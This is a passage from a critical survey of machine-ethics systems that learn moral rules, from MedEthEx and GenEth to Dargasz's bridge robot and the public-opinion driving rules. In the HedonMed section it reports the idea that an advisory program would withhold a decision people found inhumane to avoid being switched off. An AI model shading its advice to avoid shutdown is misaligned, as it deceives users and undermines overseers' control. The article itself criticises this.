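The Andersons never presented a learned principle as final. They defended MedEthEx's guesses as provisional and acknowledged that the driving rule doesn't cover everything one would expect of an assisted driving system.

They also give a small example of a rule that covers too much. Suppose that there is one duty, scored from -1 to 1, and one training case, in which the preferable action satisfies the duty and the other violates it. The difference is 2 in the positive case and -2 in the negative one, and the program learns that the first action is preferable if the difference is at least -1. This covers a difference of 0, where neither action is preferable. Entering ties as negative cases raises the bound to 1, which removes the mistake. (The published principles for MedEthEx and for driving still cover ties.)

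Refinement would help with the larger conflicts too. Suppose an ethicist enters a case in which a driver rightly leaves the lane to avoid a collision, with a difference of 2 on each duty. The program then has to restrict clause 1, and the least restrictive change is to require that the preferred action be worse on collision prevention by at most 1. This settles the new case but leaves part of the conflict, because a difference of exactly 1 on collision prevention would still satisfy clause 1 in one direction and clause 2 in the other. The ethicist would have to enter another case to resolve that.

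This is a good reply for untested guesses, since nobody can tell that such a guess is wrong without asking an ethicist. But if a principle makes each of two actions strictly preferable to the other, at least one of those verdicts is wrong, and a program can detect the contradiction by adding up bounds. By Anderson and colleagues' own standard, a principle needs refining whenever a negative case falls inside its boxes, so both principles needed refining when published. The team had chosen Horn clauses partly because a program can automatically check a principle's consistency across all cases.

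GenEth looks for contradictions between a new case and earlier ones. It could also compare the clauses it has learned and prompt the ethicist to judge a case wherever two conflict. The driving rule has only five clauses, so the ethicist would soon have been asked whether a car should stay in its lane when a child is in the way.

### Why lists of numbers, and why ILP?

According to Dyoub and colleagues, ILP has an important advantage over ordinary statistical learning because it can learn relations among the parts of a thing, while feature-based methods describe each thing by a list of attributes. The Andersons' programs make little use of this advantage. A clause in GenEth connects two actions only by subtracting their scores, whereas the grandmother rule had to connect two people through a third.

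The difference matters when the right action depends on who gains and who loses. Suppose a nurse can relieve one patient's pain only by using medication that another patient needs. An ethicist can add a feature for taking medication from another patient, and GenEth can learn from it. But if the nurse cuts short one patient's care to give another more time, the ethicist has to add a second feature or think of a broader one that fits both cases. In a relational language, a single condition could cover both cases by specifying that one person loses so that another gains.

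Anderson and Anderson doubt that ethical principles need such relations. They defend the plain list as an attempt to distil what is ethically relevant, which they say reasoning directly from stored cases wouldn't do. Their defence is reasonable for dilemmas like MedEthEx's, which involve only one patient. The plain list also keeps the principles short and makes it possible to find contradictions by simple addition, which would be much harder with relational rules. The defence is less convincing for ethics in general, because Ross's examples of killing and stealing depend on the harm and the benefit falling on different people.

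If the conditions are only bounds on numbers, other learning methods could find them too. A decision tree, for instance, classifies cases by testing their attributes in sequence. Anderson and Anderson grant that this method seems more rigorous than ILP. But they found that whatever criterion they used to choose the tests, a tree built from the driving cases gave a rule that was harder to read and covered fewer cases outside the training set.

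Readability is a good reason to prefer inductive logic programming (ILP), but coverage is a doubtful one. MedEthEx's principle contains contradictions, and any principle without them would cover fewer points, so a rule that covers fewer isn't necessarily worse.

One can extract readable rules even from a support vector machine, but Anderson and Anderson note that these rules may overlap or leave gaps, or that extracting them may require setting some training cases aside. A training set of six cases is too small for that. Their objection to overlap also applies to their own clauses, which overlap and can support opposite actions.

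Anderson and Anderson mention one extension that might help with this. A clause could have a probability based on how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the cases behind it, and when two clauses conflicted, the program could follow the one with the higher probability. But the Andersons train their programs on cases where ethicists already agree, so most clauses would have nearly the same probability. The probabilities would also measure agreement only about the training cases. Ethicists who all agree about a drifting driver and an inattentive one may never have considered the driver who leaves the lane to avoid a child.

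## How do later systems learn rules with relations and exceptions?

An ethicist could settle the case of the driver and the child with the rule "keep to your lane unless leaving it saves somebody from harm." The Andersons' clauses can express that exception only as a bound on the harm score, and they can't specify who would get hurt. Two later research groups replaced the scores with statements such as "this person is drowning" and used rules that allow exceptions. Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and their colleagues in Italy kept using ILP. The other group, in Saarbrücken, Germany, designed a simulated robot that acts on reasons and learns them from a judge's corrections.

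### Rules that hold by default

A default rule holds unless a stated exception applies. Dyoub and colleagues regard ethical rules as default rules, so they write them in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that handles exceptions. A rule looks like this:

H ← A₁, …, Aₘ, not Aₘ₊₁, …, not Aₙ

The program concludes H if A₁ to Aₘ are true and it can't prove any of the conditions after "not". "Not" therefore means that the program can't prove a condition, which is weaker than proving it false.

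Take the nurse who can relieve one patient's pain only with medication that another patient needs. An invented rule for this case could be:

wrong(take(M, X, Y)) ← needs(X, M), not more_urgent(Y, X)

It is wrong to take medication M from patient X to give to patient Y if X needs it, unless Y's need is more urgent. Given only the fact that Ann needs the morphine, the program concludes that taking it for Ben is wrong. If somebody adds that Ben's need is more urgent, the program withdraws that conclusion. Ordinary Horn clauses don't allow this, because new facts can only add conclusions. The rule also relates two people and a drug, and the Andersons doubted that ethics needs relations of this kind.

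A solver then looks for answer sets. An answer set is a collection of statements that the rules reproduce exactly when the collection itself is used to decide which "not" conditions hold. A program may have several. For example, the rules "help Ann if you are not helping Ben" and "help Ben if you are not helping Ann" have two answer sets, one in which you help Ann and one in which you help Ben. A program can therefore represent an unresolved conflict between duties without contradiction.

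### A chatbot that learns which answers are unethical

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, apply inductive logic programming (ILP) to a customer-service chatbot. Company codes of conduct require honesty but seldom specify what that means in a particular conversation. The chatbot starts with a few rules, such as that an incorrect answer is unethical. A trainer then enters questions and answers, with a verdict on each answer. The ILP program, ILED, processes these cases in small batches and revises its current rule when a new case requires it.

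| Case | Facts about the answer | Trainer's verdict | An answer is now unethical if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls the product a healthy way to lose weight; lacks supporting evidence | Unethical | it is an answer |
| 2 | Has supporting evidence | Not unethical | it lacks supporting evidence |
| 3 | Tells customers that they will get fat without the product; exploits emotions; spreads a false belief | Unethical | (no change) |
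| 4 | Exploits emotions; does not spread a false belief | Not unethical | it lacks supporting evidence, or it spreads a false belief |
| 5 | Does neither | Not unethical | (no change) |

After the first case, the program treats every answer as unethical, because a single example gives it no reason to add a condition. It also stores a stricter clause containing all the permitted facts about that case. When the second case shows that the rule is too broad, the program takes the condition about evidence from the stored clause. The rule after five cases has two clauses:

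unethical(X) ← answer(X), not_supportEvidence(X)

unethical(X) ← answer(X), spreadFalseBelief(X)

It also gives the right verdict on a sixth answer, which exploits emotions and spreads a false belief.

The third step of the published example doesn't quite work, though, on either reading of "lacks supporting evidence". The trainer entered nothing about evidence for the claim that customers will get fat. If the phrase means that somebody has established the lack, the rule doesn't cover this case, and the program should have revised the rule immediately. If it means only that no evidence is on record, the rule covers the case but also classifies as unacceptable the acceptable answers in cases 4 and 5, which have no evidence on record either. The difference between missing proof and disproof is easy to overlook, even in a language that can express it.

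The rule also leaves out emotional manipulation. Dyoub and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate customers through fear or sadness, but the trainer accepts the fourth answer even though it "exploits emotions". Perhaps that answer made only an ordinary emotional appeal, which they allow. The program has one label for both manipulation and ordinary appeals, and it can't add another because it can use only the conditions that the researchers list in advance, in templates called mode declarations. They listed three: missing evidence, false beliefs and exploited emotions. If the chatbot gave away a customer's address, no rule built from these conditions could capture what was wrong.

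Each of the three conditions describes a single answer, so the chatbot's rules are still lists of attributes, with yes-or-no values instead of scores. Dyoub and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with ILED on a small set of examples and reported no accuracy figures.

### A dialogue monitor and a care robot

Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, built a prototype that watches a customer-service chat and reports unethical answers. In their example, a customer asks about a product's features, and the reply is that the product is environmentally friendly. The system's background knowledge lists this as a sensitive slogan, and the system has learned the following rule:

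unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)

Nobody has recorded that the slogan is relevant, so the program treats it as irrelevant and classifies the answer as unethical. If somebody later records that it is relevant, the program withdraws the verdict. When no rule settles a case, a human expert labels it, and ILED learns a new rule.

The exception works, but a person still has to make the difficult judgment of whether the slogan is relevant. Until someone does, the system flags every environmental claim on its list, even if the customer asked about the environment. Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on what they call "a very small set of examples", and its translator can handle only simple sentences.

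In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), a care robot called Hal learns from a human teacher called Robin. Carla, who lives in a care home, asks Hal to take insulin for her from Dave, another resident. Robin asks whether Dave is diabetic, since taking his insulin could then harm him. The training data contain six records, each of a person who has insulin at a particular time. In three of them, the person is known not to be diabetic at that time, and taking the insulin is acceptable. In the other three, that fact is missing, and taking the insulin is unethical. The learning program, XHAIL, collects the three unethical cases, builds the most detailed clause it can for each, and then generalises:

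unethical(takeInsulinFrom, P, T) ← person(P), time(T), not notdiabetic(P, T)

The double negative makes the rule cautious, so Hal must not take the insulin unless he knows the person isn't diabetic. Hal's other rule, about leaving one's room during the COVID-19 pandemic, has the opposite default. Helping a resident go out is unethical if the resident is known to be infected, so without a positive test Hal may help. Both defaults seem reasonable, but a scale on which 0 means "neither" has no obvious way to distinguish them.

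But the insulin rule doesn't include Carla, so its verdict would be the same if she were about to die and Dave had a year's supply. The language could express a rule about both of them, like the invented one about morphine, but neither the training records nor the permitted conditions include the person who needs the insulin.

The infection rule has a different gap. In Dyoub and colleagues' final example, Sara asks to go to the gym, and Hal refuses because she tested positive two days earlier. But the learned rule applies only if the positive result and the outing have the same time. In one training record, a person tests positive at time 2, and it is acceptable for them to go out at time 3. To refuse Sara, Hal would need another rule that an infection lasts for several days, but the published background knowledge only lists people, times and actions. Both cases are illustrations, and Dyoub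 and colleagues did not test Hal's rules on new situations.

### Horty's account of reasons

The Saarbrücken group started from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If the program is rewarded for good deeds and penalised for bad ones, it weighs them by adding numbers. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that reasons come in different kinds and should not be treated merely as numbers that can always be added up. Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner because you have to save a drowning child. The promise was still a reason to go, which helps explain why you feel you should apologise, but a single total does not record that outweighed reason.

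The philosopher John Horty represents reasons as default rules. The fact that somebody is drowning is a reason to rescue them, so it becomes the premise of a rule whose conclusion is the duty to rescue. Horty's default theories consist of facts, default rules and an order of priority, which may leave some rules unranked. To find out what an agent ought to do, one considers each set of rules that it might accept. Given such a set, a rule is

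- triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules;
- conflicted if the facts and those conclusions imply that the rule's own conclusion is false;
- defeated if some triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that excludes this rule's conclusion.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. Horty calls a set of rules a proper scenario if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given that set.

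### The robot at the bridge

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a simulated robot on this account. The robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It may knock people off the bridge, and other people fall in from the shore. Nobody can get out of the water without help. Two rules matter:

- somebody is on the bridge → do not push anyone off;
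- somebody is in the water → rescue them.

Suppose the robot has learned both rules but no priority between them. One person is drowning, and another is on the bridge, in the robot's way. The robot can reach the drowning person fastest by stepping forward, but doing so may knock the other person into the river. The robot works out that no available action fulfils both duties and adds this to its facts. The table shows which rules are binding for each set it could accept, before and after a correction.

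| Rules accepted | Binding before the correction | Binding after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | Rescue |
| Do not push | Do not push | None |
| Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Both | None | None |

Before the correction, two sets of rules match their own binding rules, one containing only "do not push" and the other only "rescue". The robot picks one at random. If it picks "do not push", a filter blocks the step forward, and the robot chooses the remaining action that best serves its delivery.

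A moral judge then objects, naming the duty that the robot should have fulfilled (rescue) and the fact that was the reason for it (somebody is in the water). The robot adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't have it yet and ranks it above every rule it has just followed. The only proper scenario is now "rescue" alone. The next time this conflict arises, a neural network that has learned to reach people in the water takes control.

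MedEthEx, which uses ILP, receives only a verdict and has to infer which differences justified it. Dargasz's judge instead supplies both the premise and the conclusion, so the robot can't attach the duty to the wrong fact, but the judge has to know the reason for the verdict.

The robot does generalise when it ranks rules, and it can do so wrongly. Suppose it also has a rule against blocking ambulances, and is following both that rule and the rule against pushing when the judge objects. The robot then ranks rescue above both rules, although only the rule against pushing conflicted with rescue.

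Disagreement between judges is a more serious problem. If one judge ranks rescue above not pushing and another later ranks them the other way round, the published algorithm keeps both rankings, because it never removes a ranking. Each rule then defeats the other. The only proper scenario is the empty set, so the robot derives no duty and carries on with its delivery. MedEthEx couldn't learn from ethicists who disagreed either, but its failure would have been obvious during training.

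### What the robot did

In Dargasz's experiments, the judge was a program that already contained both rules and put rescue first. After 100 rounds of feedback, the robot had the same rules in the same order. This shows that the update procedure works, but not how well the robot would learn from people, who forget things and change their minds.

Dargasz then ran 1,000 tests on a small grid. The robot delivered its package in all 1,000. Somebody was in the water in 631 tests, and the robot rescued them every time. It also pushed somebody off the bridge 44 times, always when the two duties conflicted.

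For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent on a single reward that combined delivering the package, rescuing people and not pushing them. That agent also made every delivery, and it pushed nobody. It carried out 874 rescues, one for each run in which somebody was in the water. Its larger number of rescues doesn't mean that it was better at rescuing, because it had learned where a person would fall in and waited there, while the reason-based robot often finished its delivery before anyone fell. But pushing nobody was a real advantage, because the drowning person could stay afloat long enough for the agent to wait one step until the bridge was clear.

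Dargasz replies, fairly, that this agent exploited a peculiarity of the simulation, whereas the judge didn't know how long a person could stay afloat. But most human judges who didn't know this would probably still want a robot to wait a moment before knocking somebody into a river.

In further tests, every run started in the dilemma, and both drowning and pushing depended on chance. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed somebody in 456 of 1,000 runs and completed its rescue in 761. With a 30% chance, it pushed somebody in 450 runs and completed its rescue in only 413. The robot's priorities stayed the same because its rules include only whether somebody is in the water, not how likely a rescue is to succeed.

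Dargasz sees some merit in this. An agent that maximises reward might suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, at a threshold that nobody chose. But Dargasz accepts that a large change in the odds may well be morally important. In one version of Horty's theory, priorities depend on reasons, so not pushing could come first when the bridge is about to clear. (Holism about reasons goes further by allowing a consideration to count for an action in one case and against it in another.) Dargasz's robot uses the simpler version with a fixed order.

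Even a correct rule doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the robot still recognised its duty but tended to go to the old place. It made only 99 rescues in the 396 runs where somebody was in the water. Retraining the rescue network fixed this without any change to the rules. The judge and the robot also applied the ban on pushing differently. The judge objected whenever the robot stepped onto an occupied bridge, while the robot had learned only to avoid knocking people off.

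On a larger grid with three bridges, somebody was in the water in 577 runs, and the robot made 568 rescues. All 40 pushes again occurred in conflicts. The method for calculating the other agent's reward didn't finish within the two-hour limit, so the explicit rules have a practical advantage on this grid.

### Rules with variables

GRACE, which Jahn and colleagues illustrate with an AI therapist, is a successor to this robot. Its rules contain variables. One rule protects any sensitive information X, and another requires the therapist to follow any wish X that the patient expresses. When the patient mentions his location, the program substitutes it for X. A premise can also combine several facts, whereas Dargasz's judge can give only one fact as a reason. A separate guard checks each action before the therapist carries it out. For example, if the therapist has to report a danger, the guard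 can block a call to any number other than an emergency number.

Variables let GRACE distinguish one person or wish from another. The rules of the robot at the bridge can express that somebody is in the water, but not who. GRACE still ranks only whole rules, not different instances of the same rule. If two patients are in danger, the rule about reporting danger applies to both, and the ranking doesn't determine whom to help first.

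### What people still have to supply

All these systems learn some of their rules, but people have to give them a good deal first.

| System | Predicates | Background rules and facts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Three possible grounds for calling an answer unethical | A few starting rules, such as the one about incorrect answers | A verdict on every training answer |
| Dialogue monitor | The conditions that a learned rule may contain | The clear parts of the company's code and a list of sensitive slogans | An expert's verdict when no rule applies |
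| Care robot | Conditions such as "not diabetic" and "positive test" | Lists of people, times and actions | The teacher's verdict on every record |
| Bridge robot | Two facts and two duties | None needed at the bridge | The neglected duty and the reason for it, when the robot goes wrong |
| GRACE | Types of fact and types of action | Any starting rules and priorities | The expected type of action and the reason for it |

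Dargasz designed rewards for the bridge robot's neural networks that determine what "rescue" and "do not push" mean in practice. The table leaves these rewards out, so the robot seems to need the least human input. GenEth prompts an ethicist for a new feature when two cases contradict each other, but ILED and XHAIL search only among the conditions in their mode declarations, which the researchers write by hand.

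Replacing scores with statements also doesn't remove the need to describe the situation. The simulation always gives the robot correct information about whether somebody is in the water. A real robot would have to tell a drowning person from a swimmer, and its rule would treat someone who is merely tired as either drowning or not drowning.

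## Do ethicists agree with the learned rules, and should that settle the matter?

Dargasz tested the bridge robot against the same artificial judge that had trained it. Anderson and Anderson gave GenEth a harder test by comparing its answers with those of five ethicists, only one of whom worked on the project.

### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether people could tell its answers from a person's. Anderson and Anderson's Ethical Turing Test instead compares a program's answers with an ethicist's. Both choose the better of two actions in each dilemma, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's, though the Andersons set no pass mark.

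The test had 28 questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The five ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. The project's own ethicist agreed on all 28 questions, while the other four disagreed on 3, 3, 4 and 7. Without the project's ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

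The 85% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Each question had only two options, so random guessing would match about half the answers. A simple rule can do better than guessing. For example, a car that always took control from the driver would be right in four of the six driving cases used for training.

All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11. The 17 dissenting answers all fall on those 11 questions, with at most two on each, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one.

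| Number of questions | Votes for and against the program, all five ethicists | The same without the project's ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5 to 0 | 4 to 0 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 6 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 2 |

On every question, at least half of the four outside ethicists supported the program's answer, so no set of answers could have matched theirs more than 95 times. The missing 15% is entirely due to the ethicists disagreeing with one another. On average, two of them gave the same answer only 77% of the time.

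But the Andersons also conclude that the majorities show a consensus on all 28 dilemmas, which is too strong. On six of the questions, the outside ethicists were evenly divided, so the majority depended on the project's own ethicist.

The Andersons thought they could improve the result by rewording the questions to emphasize the ethical features more. That might prevent some misunderstandings, but it would also do part of the scoring for the ethicists, who would no longer have to notice the features themselves.

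Seventeen of the questions were training cases. GenEth's principles reproduce the verdicts on these cases by design, so the questions test only whether other ethicists share those verdicts. This is useful to check because the verdicts were supposed to reflect a consensus. Only the other 11 questions test how the principles handle cases they weren't trained on.

Two of those 11 concern driving. In one, the driver is slightly over the speed limit, and in the other, the driver brakes for a bale of hay, with no mention of a vehicle behind. If the Andersons scored mild speeding in the obvious way, the program's answer was that the car should take control, and the project's ethicist agreed. The clauses of the driving rule conflict when the choice is between staying in lane and saving somebody's life, but none of the eight driving questions includes that choice, so the test could not have revealed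 the fault.

The ethicists disagreed most about MedEthEx's dilemma, whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The Andersons reply that nobody is likely to let a machine work alone in such a sensitive area, and they are reassured by the clearer agreement in the other three. Yet they had started with this dilemma because biomedical ethicists agree more often than other ethicists. In her 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson still described it as one "where the ethics is clear". The abstract of Anderson and Anderson's longer 2018 account mentions the test again but adds no figures.

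### Are ethicists' intuitions good evidence?

Hooker and Kim doubt that agreement with ethicists is a good standard. They say that an intuition isn't an argument, and they cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details of a situation changed people's moral intuitions.

The Andersons reply that they don't rely on just anybody's intuitions. They believe expertise comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of a dilemma. Hooker and Kim answer that professionals' intuitions don't differ significantly from those of ordinary people.

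Their evidence for this is weak, as they partly admit in a footnote. The review they cite covers studies of whether ethicists live by their own ethical beliefs, not studies of ethicists' intuitions. Hooker and Kim connect the two by assuming that people often use intuitions to guide their behaviour. But ethicists who behave no better than other people may still judge cases better, just as a doctor who smokes may still know how smoking harms the lungs. A direct test would change an irrelevant detail in a dilemma and measure whether ethicists' verdicts shift less than other people's.

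Hooker and Kim also think that relying on intuition defeats the purpose of machine ethics. They argue that a main reason for building autonomous vehicles is that human error causes so many accidents, so it makes little sense to train machines on human judgement. The comparison isn't very close, because drivers often make mistakes when they are tired or have only a second to react, whereas an ethicist entering a case into GenEth has hours to think about it.

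### Deriving rules from consistent reasons

Hooker and Kim instead derive ethical rules from the idea that reasons must be consistent. They assume that people always act for reasons, so every action has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which they call an action plan. A shopper's action plan might be "if I would like a new watch and can get away with stealing one, I will steal one".

If these conditions are a sufficient reason for one person, they are a sufficient reason for anyone who meets them. This leads to the generalisation principle, under which you must be able to rationally believe that your reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted as you do. The thief can't rationally believe this, because if everyone who wanted a watch and could get away with stealing one did so, the shop would lock up its watches and hire guards, and nobody could get away with it.

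In symbols, let C(a) mean that the conditions hold for agent a, A(a) that a performs the action, and C(x) ⇒ A(x) that x takes the conditions as sufficient reason for the action. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "a can rationally believe that". The plan passes only if

◇P(C(a) and A(a) and, for every x, C(x) ⇒ A(x))

People could cheat by describing their reasons very narrowly. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren to get through heavy traffic because he is late for a meeting with his boss. Few ambulance drivers are ever in that position, so he could still get away with it if all of them did the same. Hooker and Kim therefore require the plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is that it is important to be on time. A plan based on that reason fails because the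 city would crack down if every ambulance driver in a hurry used the siren.

This is an ingenious repair, but it depends heavily on how someone describes the reasons. Hooker and Kim claim to have removed any reliance on moral intuition and to need human judgement only in matters of fact. But someone still has to decide how general the driver's reason was, and the verdict depends on that decision.

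The principle also seems to forbid innocent behaviour. Suppose you shop at eight on Tuesdays because the shop is empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty shop came at that time, it would be full, so your reason would fail in the same way as the thief's. Hooker and Kim could look for a more general reason for the trip, one that does pass. But they would only look for it because of the intuition that shopping early is obviously not wrong.

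They add two more principles. One forbids plans that interfere with other people's plans, and the other requires the agent to choose, from the actions that pass these tests, one the agent can rationally believe does the most good.

The Andersons hold that a system should not notify the overseer when a patient refuses a medication that would only make her more comfortable. Together, the three principles imply that it should, because Hooker and Kim assume that notifying would do more good and would pass the generalisation principle, and they deny that it violates the patient's autonomy.

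If notifying would make the patient lose some privileges, Hooker and Kim allow it only when she has given informed consent beforehand. The staff should discuss the policy with her instead of just handing her papers, and she needs a realistic alternative to agreeing. This is sensible advice whichever theory is right, and an ethicist could enter consent into GenEth as a feature. It is harder to accept the bare verdict that a machine should report somebody for declining a little comfort. Hooker and Kim can dismiss that reaction as one more intuition, but then it is hard to see what would count as evidence against their principles.

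### Who decides which exceptions are needed?

Utilitarians have a similar complaint about the Andersons' standard. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, object to the claim that Ross's theory is better than its rivals because it allows for "needed exceptions". Calling an exception needed assumes that the everyday judgement behind it is correct, which is exactly what a utilitarian may dispute. Lucas and Comstock conclude that the Andersons beg the question. (A draft of the chapter, *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, is milder and only wonders whether they do.)

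The Andersons gave up Jeremy, their utilitarian program, because its theory conflicted with ethicists' intuitions, and they later graded GenEth by its agreement with ethicists. Under that test, a utilitarian program that correctly rejected a common intuition would get a lower score for doing so.

Lucas and Comstock defend satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, which takes happiness to be the only good and counts an action as right if its expected result is good enough, even if it isn't the best possible. They imagine a program called HedonMed that follows this theory. When time or information is short, HedonMed uses rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties, an idea Lucas and Comstock take from the philosopher R. M. Hare. Otherwise, it calculates expected results, giving weight to autonomy only because feeling in control is an important part of a good life. HedonMed would therefore sometimes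 override a fully autonomous refusal, which MedEthEx never does.

But Lucas and Comstock also beg the question. Their argument assumes that people have one overriding duty, to bring about enough expected welfare, and their draft defends this premise only briefly. They also support their theory by pointing out that it gives the intuitively correct verdict in EthEl's case. And they admit that both programs would start from experts' intuitions, since there is nowhere else to begin.

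The disagreement is about what may later overrule an intuition. GenEth's ethicist can give up a verdict that conflicts with another verdict, in the spirit of reflective equilibrium. Lucas and Comstock want to go further and let a program drop a whole duty after enough calculation.

They recognise that people might not put up with this. If HedonMed announced a decision that everyone considered wildly inhumane, people would switch it off, so the program would have a decisive reason not to announce it. This is a bad feature in an advisor, because users would sometimes get advice they could tolerate instead of the advice the program would otherwise have given, and they couldn't tell which they were getting. With GenEth, people can at least see that the advice depends on ethicists.

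### What if ethicists disagree?

The Andersons don't need ethicists to be right about everything, since they would keep machines out of decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, make the same point and compare it to the difference between active and passive euthanasia. They add that keeping machines out of disputed areas means losing their benefits, since autonomous cars, for example, could prevent many accidents. They also think that excluding machines would do nothing to encourage the debate that might settle the dispute.

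These replies are much stronger against robots than against advisors, because an advisor can leave a disputed case to the user. Michael Anderson told interviewers in 2021 that a robot can pick either action if it runs out of time and the competing duties are very closely matched. That works for a near tie, but ethicists can also disagree because each side is certain that the other is badly wrong, and then a random choice will seem outrageous to somebody.

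It is also unclear how much agreement is enough. If a vote of 3 to 2 counts as genuine disagreement, GenEth should have declined to answer six of the 28 questions in its test.

### Asking the public

For a long time, the Andersons thought machines shouldn't act autonomously where lives were at stake, because such decisions are too controversial. Susan Leigh Anderson changed her mind about driverless cars after discussions with the researcher Edmond Awad. She still thinks applied ethicists have expertise that others lack. But she argued in the 2021 interview that everyone agrees causing the least harm is a central concern, and that driverless cars would kill fewer people than tired and distracted human drivers do. The public has resisted the cars, partly because one killed somebody in Arizona. People might accept them if they could decide by majority what the cars should do when a death is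 unavoidable.

She considers this consistent with her earlier view that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, because humans give the cars their rules and remain accountable for the results. That seems too easy, since humans also give a medical robot its rules, and the same reasoning would allow machines into every area from which the Andersons had excluded them. Her argument about lives saved is better, but it supports following public opinion only as a way to get the cars accepted and doesn't show that the public's answers are correct.

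Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, describe a method in which experts choose the features that matter, researchers build dilemmas that vary them, and members of the public vote on each dilemma. An ILP program then learns a principle from the majority's verdicts. Awad and colleagues recommend using public opinion to break ties when experts can't agree. A majority vote also gives ILP the single verdict per case that it needs.

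They tried the method on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare. About 1,200 people gave roughly 15,500 responses. The scores mostly count people. In one dilemma, a car that continues will kill two men who are crossing legally, and a car that swerves will kill one woman who is crossing illegally:

| Action | Persons | Females | Adults | Law-abiding | Males | Young |
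|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | -2 | 0 |
| Swerve | 2 | -1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Difference (swerve minus continue) | 1 | -2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The majority chose to swerve. In all 16 dilemmas, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally. In eight of them, this meant two deaths instead of one, and in four of those eight, the two who died were children.

The program learned two clauses, either of which makes an action preferable:

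1. females ≥ -3, law-abiding ≥ -2 and young ≥ -1
2. males ≥ 2, law-abiding ≥ -2 and young ≥ -1

Awad and colleagues sum up the public's policy as sparing the legal over the illegal, but these clauses express it badly. Suppose the car must hit one of two men, only one of whom is crossing legally. The difference on the law-abiding score is 2 or -2, depending on which man the car spares, and the first clause allows both values. The principle therefore gives the car no reason to spare the man who obeyed the law. The clauses also refer to sex and age, although a single condition on legality would fit all 16 verdicts. Awad and colleagues quote German guidelines for automated driving that strictly prohibit distinctions based on sex or age.

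To get a more readable policy, they use a second procedure, which starts from the strictest possible clause and loosens it until it covers every positive case. Their worked example goes wrong. It uses verdicts from an invented policy with which they had demonstrated the method, not the public's verdicts, and the resulting clause also covers negative cases, including the reverse of the dilemma in the table. Applied to the public's verdicts, the procedure gives:

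*law-abiding ≥ 3, persons ≥ -1, adults ≥ -1 and young ≥ -1*

Under this clause, the car should spare a group with a large enough advantage on legality if at most one more person dies as a result. The clause doesn't settle the case of the two men either, because none of the dilemmas was a choice between two individuals. But a citizen could read this policy and object to it.

Many citizens might well object. Visitors to the website were mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, and Awad and colleagues would prefer a nationally representative sample. They also warn that majorities can be biased, poorly informed or unfair to minorities, so they want experts to supervise the process.

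Susan Anderson wanted to consult the public in order to reduce deaths, but in half of these dilemmas the majority chose the option that killed more people. She could answer that such dilemmas are very rare, while the ordinary accidents that driverless cars would prevent are common, so following the majority would still save lives overall. That is a good reason for a government to adopt the policy, but not a reason to think that two children should die because they crossed the road illegally.

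Expert supervision again raises the question of whose judgement to trust, because the experts choose the features before anyone votes. Awad and colleagues concede that this choice can be biased and can greatly affect the outcome, and they suggest that citizens could help make it. A citizen might point out, for instance, that a child who crosses illegally gets the same -1 for legality as an adult who does.

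## What is lost when a moral concept becomes a small integer?

Suppose two adults cross a road illegally. One is running after a toddler, and the other can't be bothered to wait for the light. In the dilemmas that Awad and colleagues put to the public, both would get the same score for legality, so a car that followed the public's policy would have to treat them alike. Most people would want it to spare the first. Any program that works from scores can miss such a difference, however it learned its rule.

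### The cell argument

The program applies its learned rule only to a situation's scores, so two situations with the same scores always get the same verdict. If they deserve different verdicts, the program is wrong about at least one of them.

A decision tree or a neural network that worked from the same scores would have the same limit as inductive logic programming. Suppose 100 patients have identical scores, and doctors should challenge 70 of their refusals and accept the other 30. The most accurate rule based on those scores challenges all 100 and gets 30 wrong. More training cases could only help the program learn which verdict is right for most of these patients.

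The Andersons accept this logic, since GenEth relies on it to detect that its scores omit something. They also hold that all that matters ethically about an action is the degree to which it has each relevant feature. That may be true for some ideal list of features with fine enough degrees, but the critics' objection only requires it to be false for the short lists in the published programs.

To show that scoring loses something, though, one has to find situations with the same scores that call for different treatment. Every description, even one in ordinary words, groups different situations together, and a cell with a million different patients does no harm if they should all get the same answer.

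### Autonomy: many causes, one score

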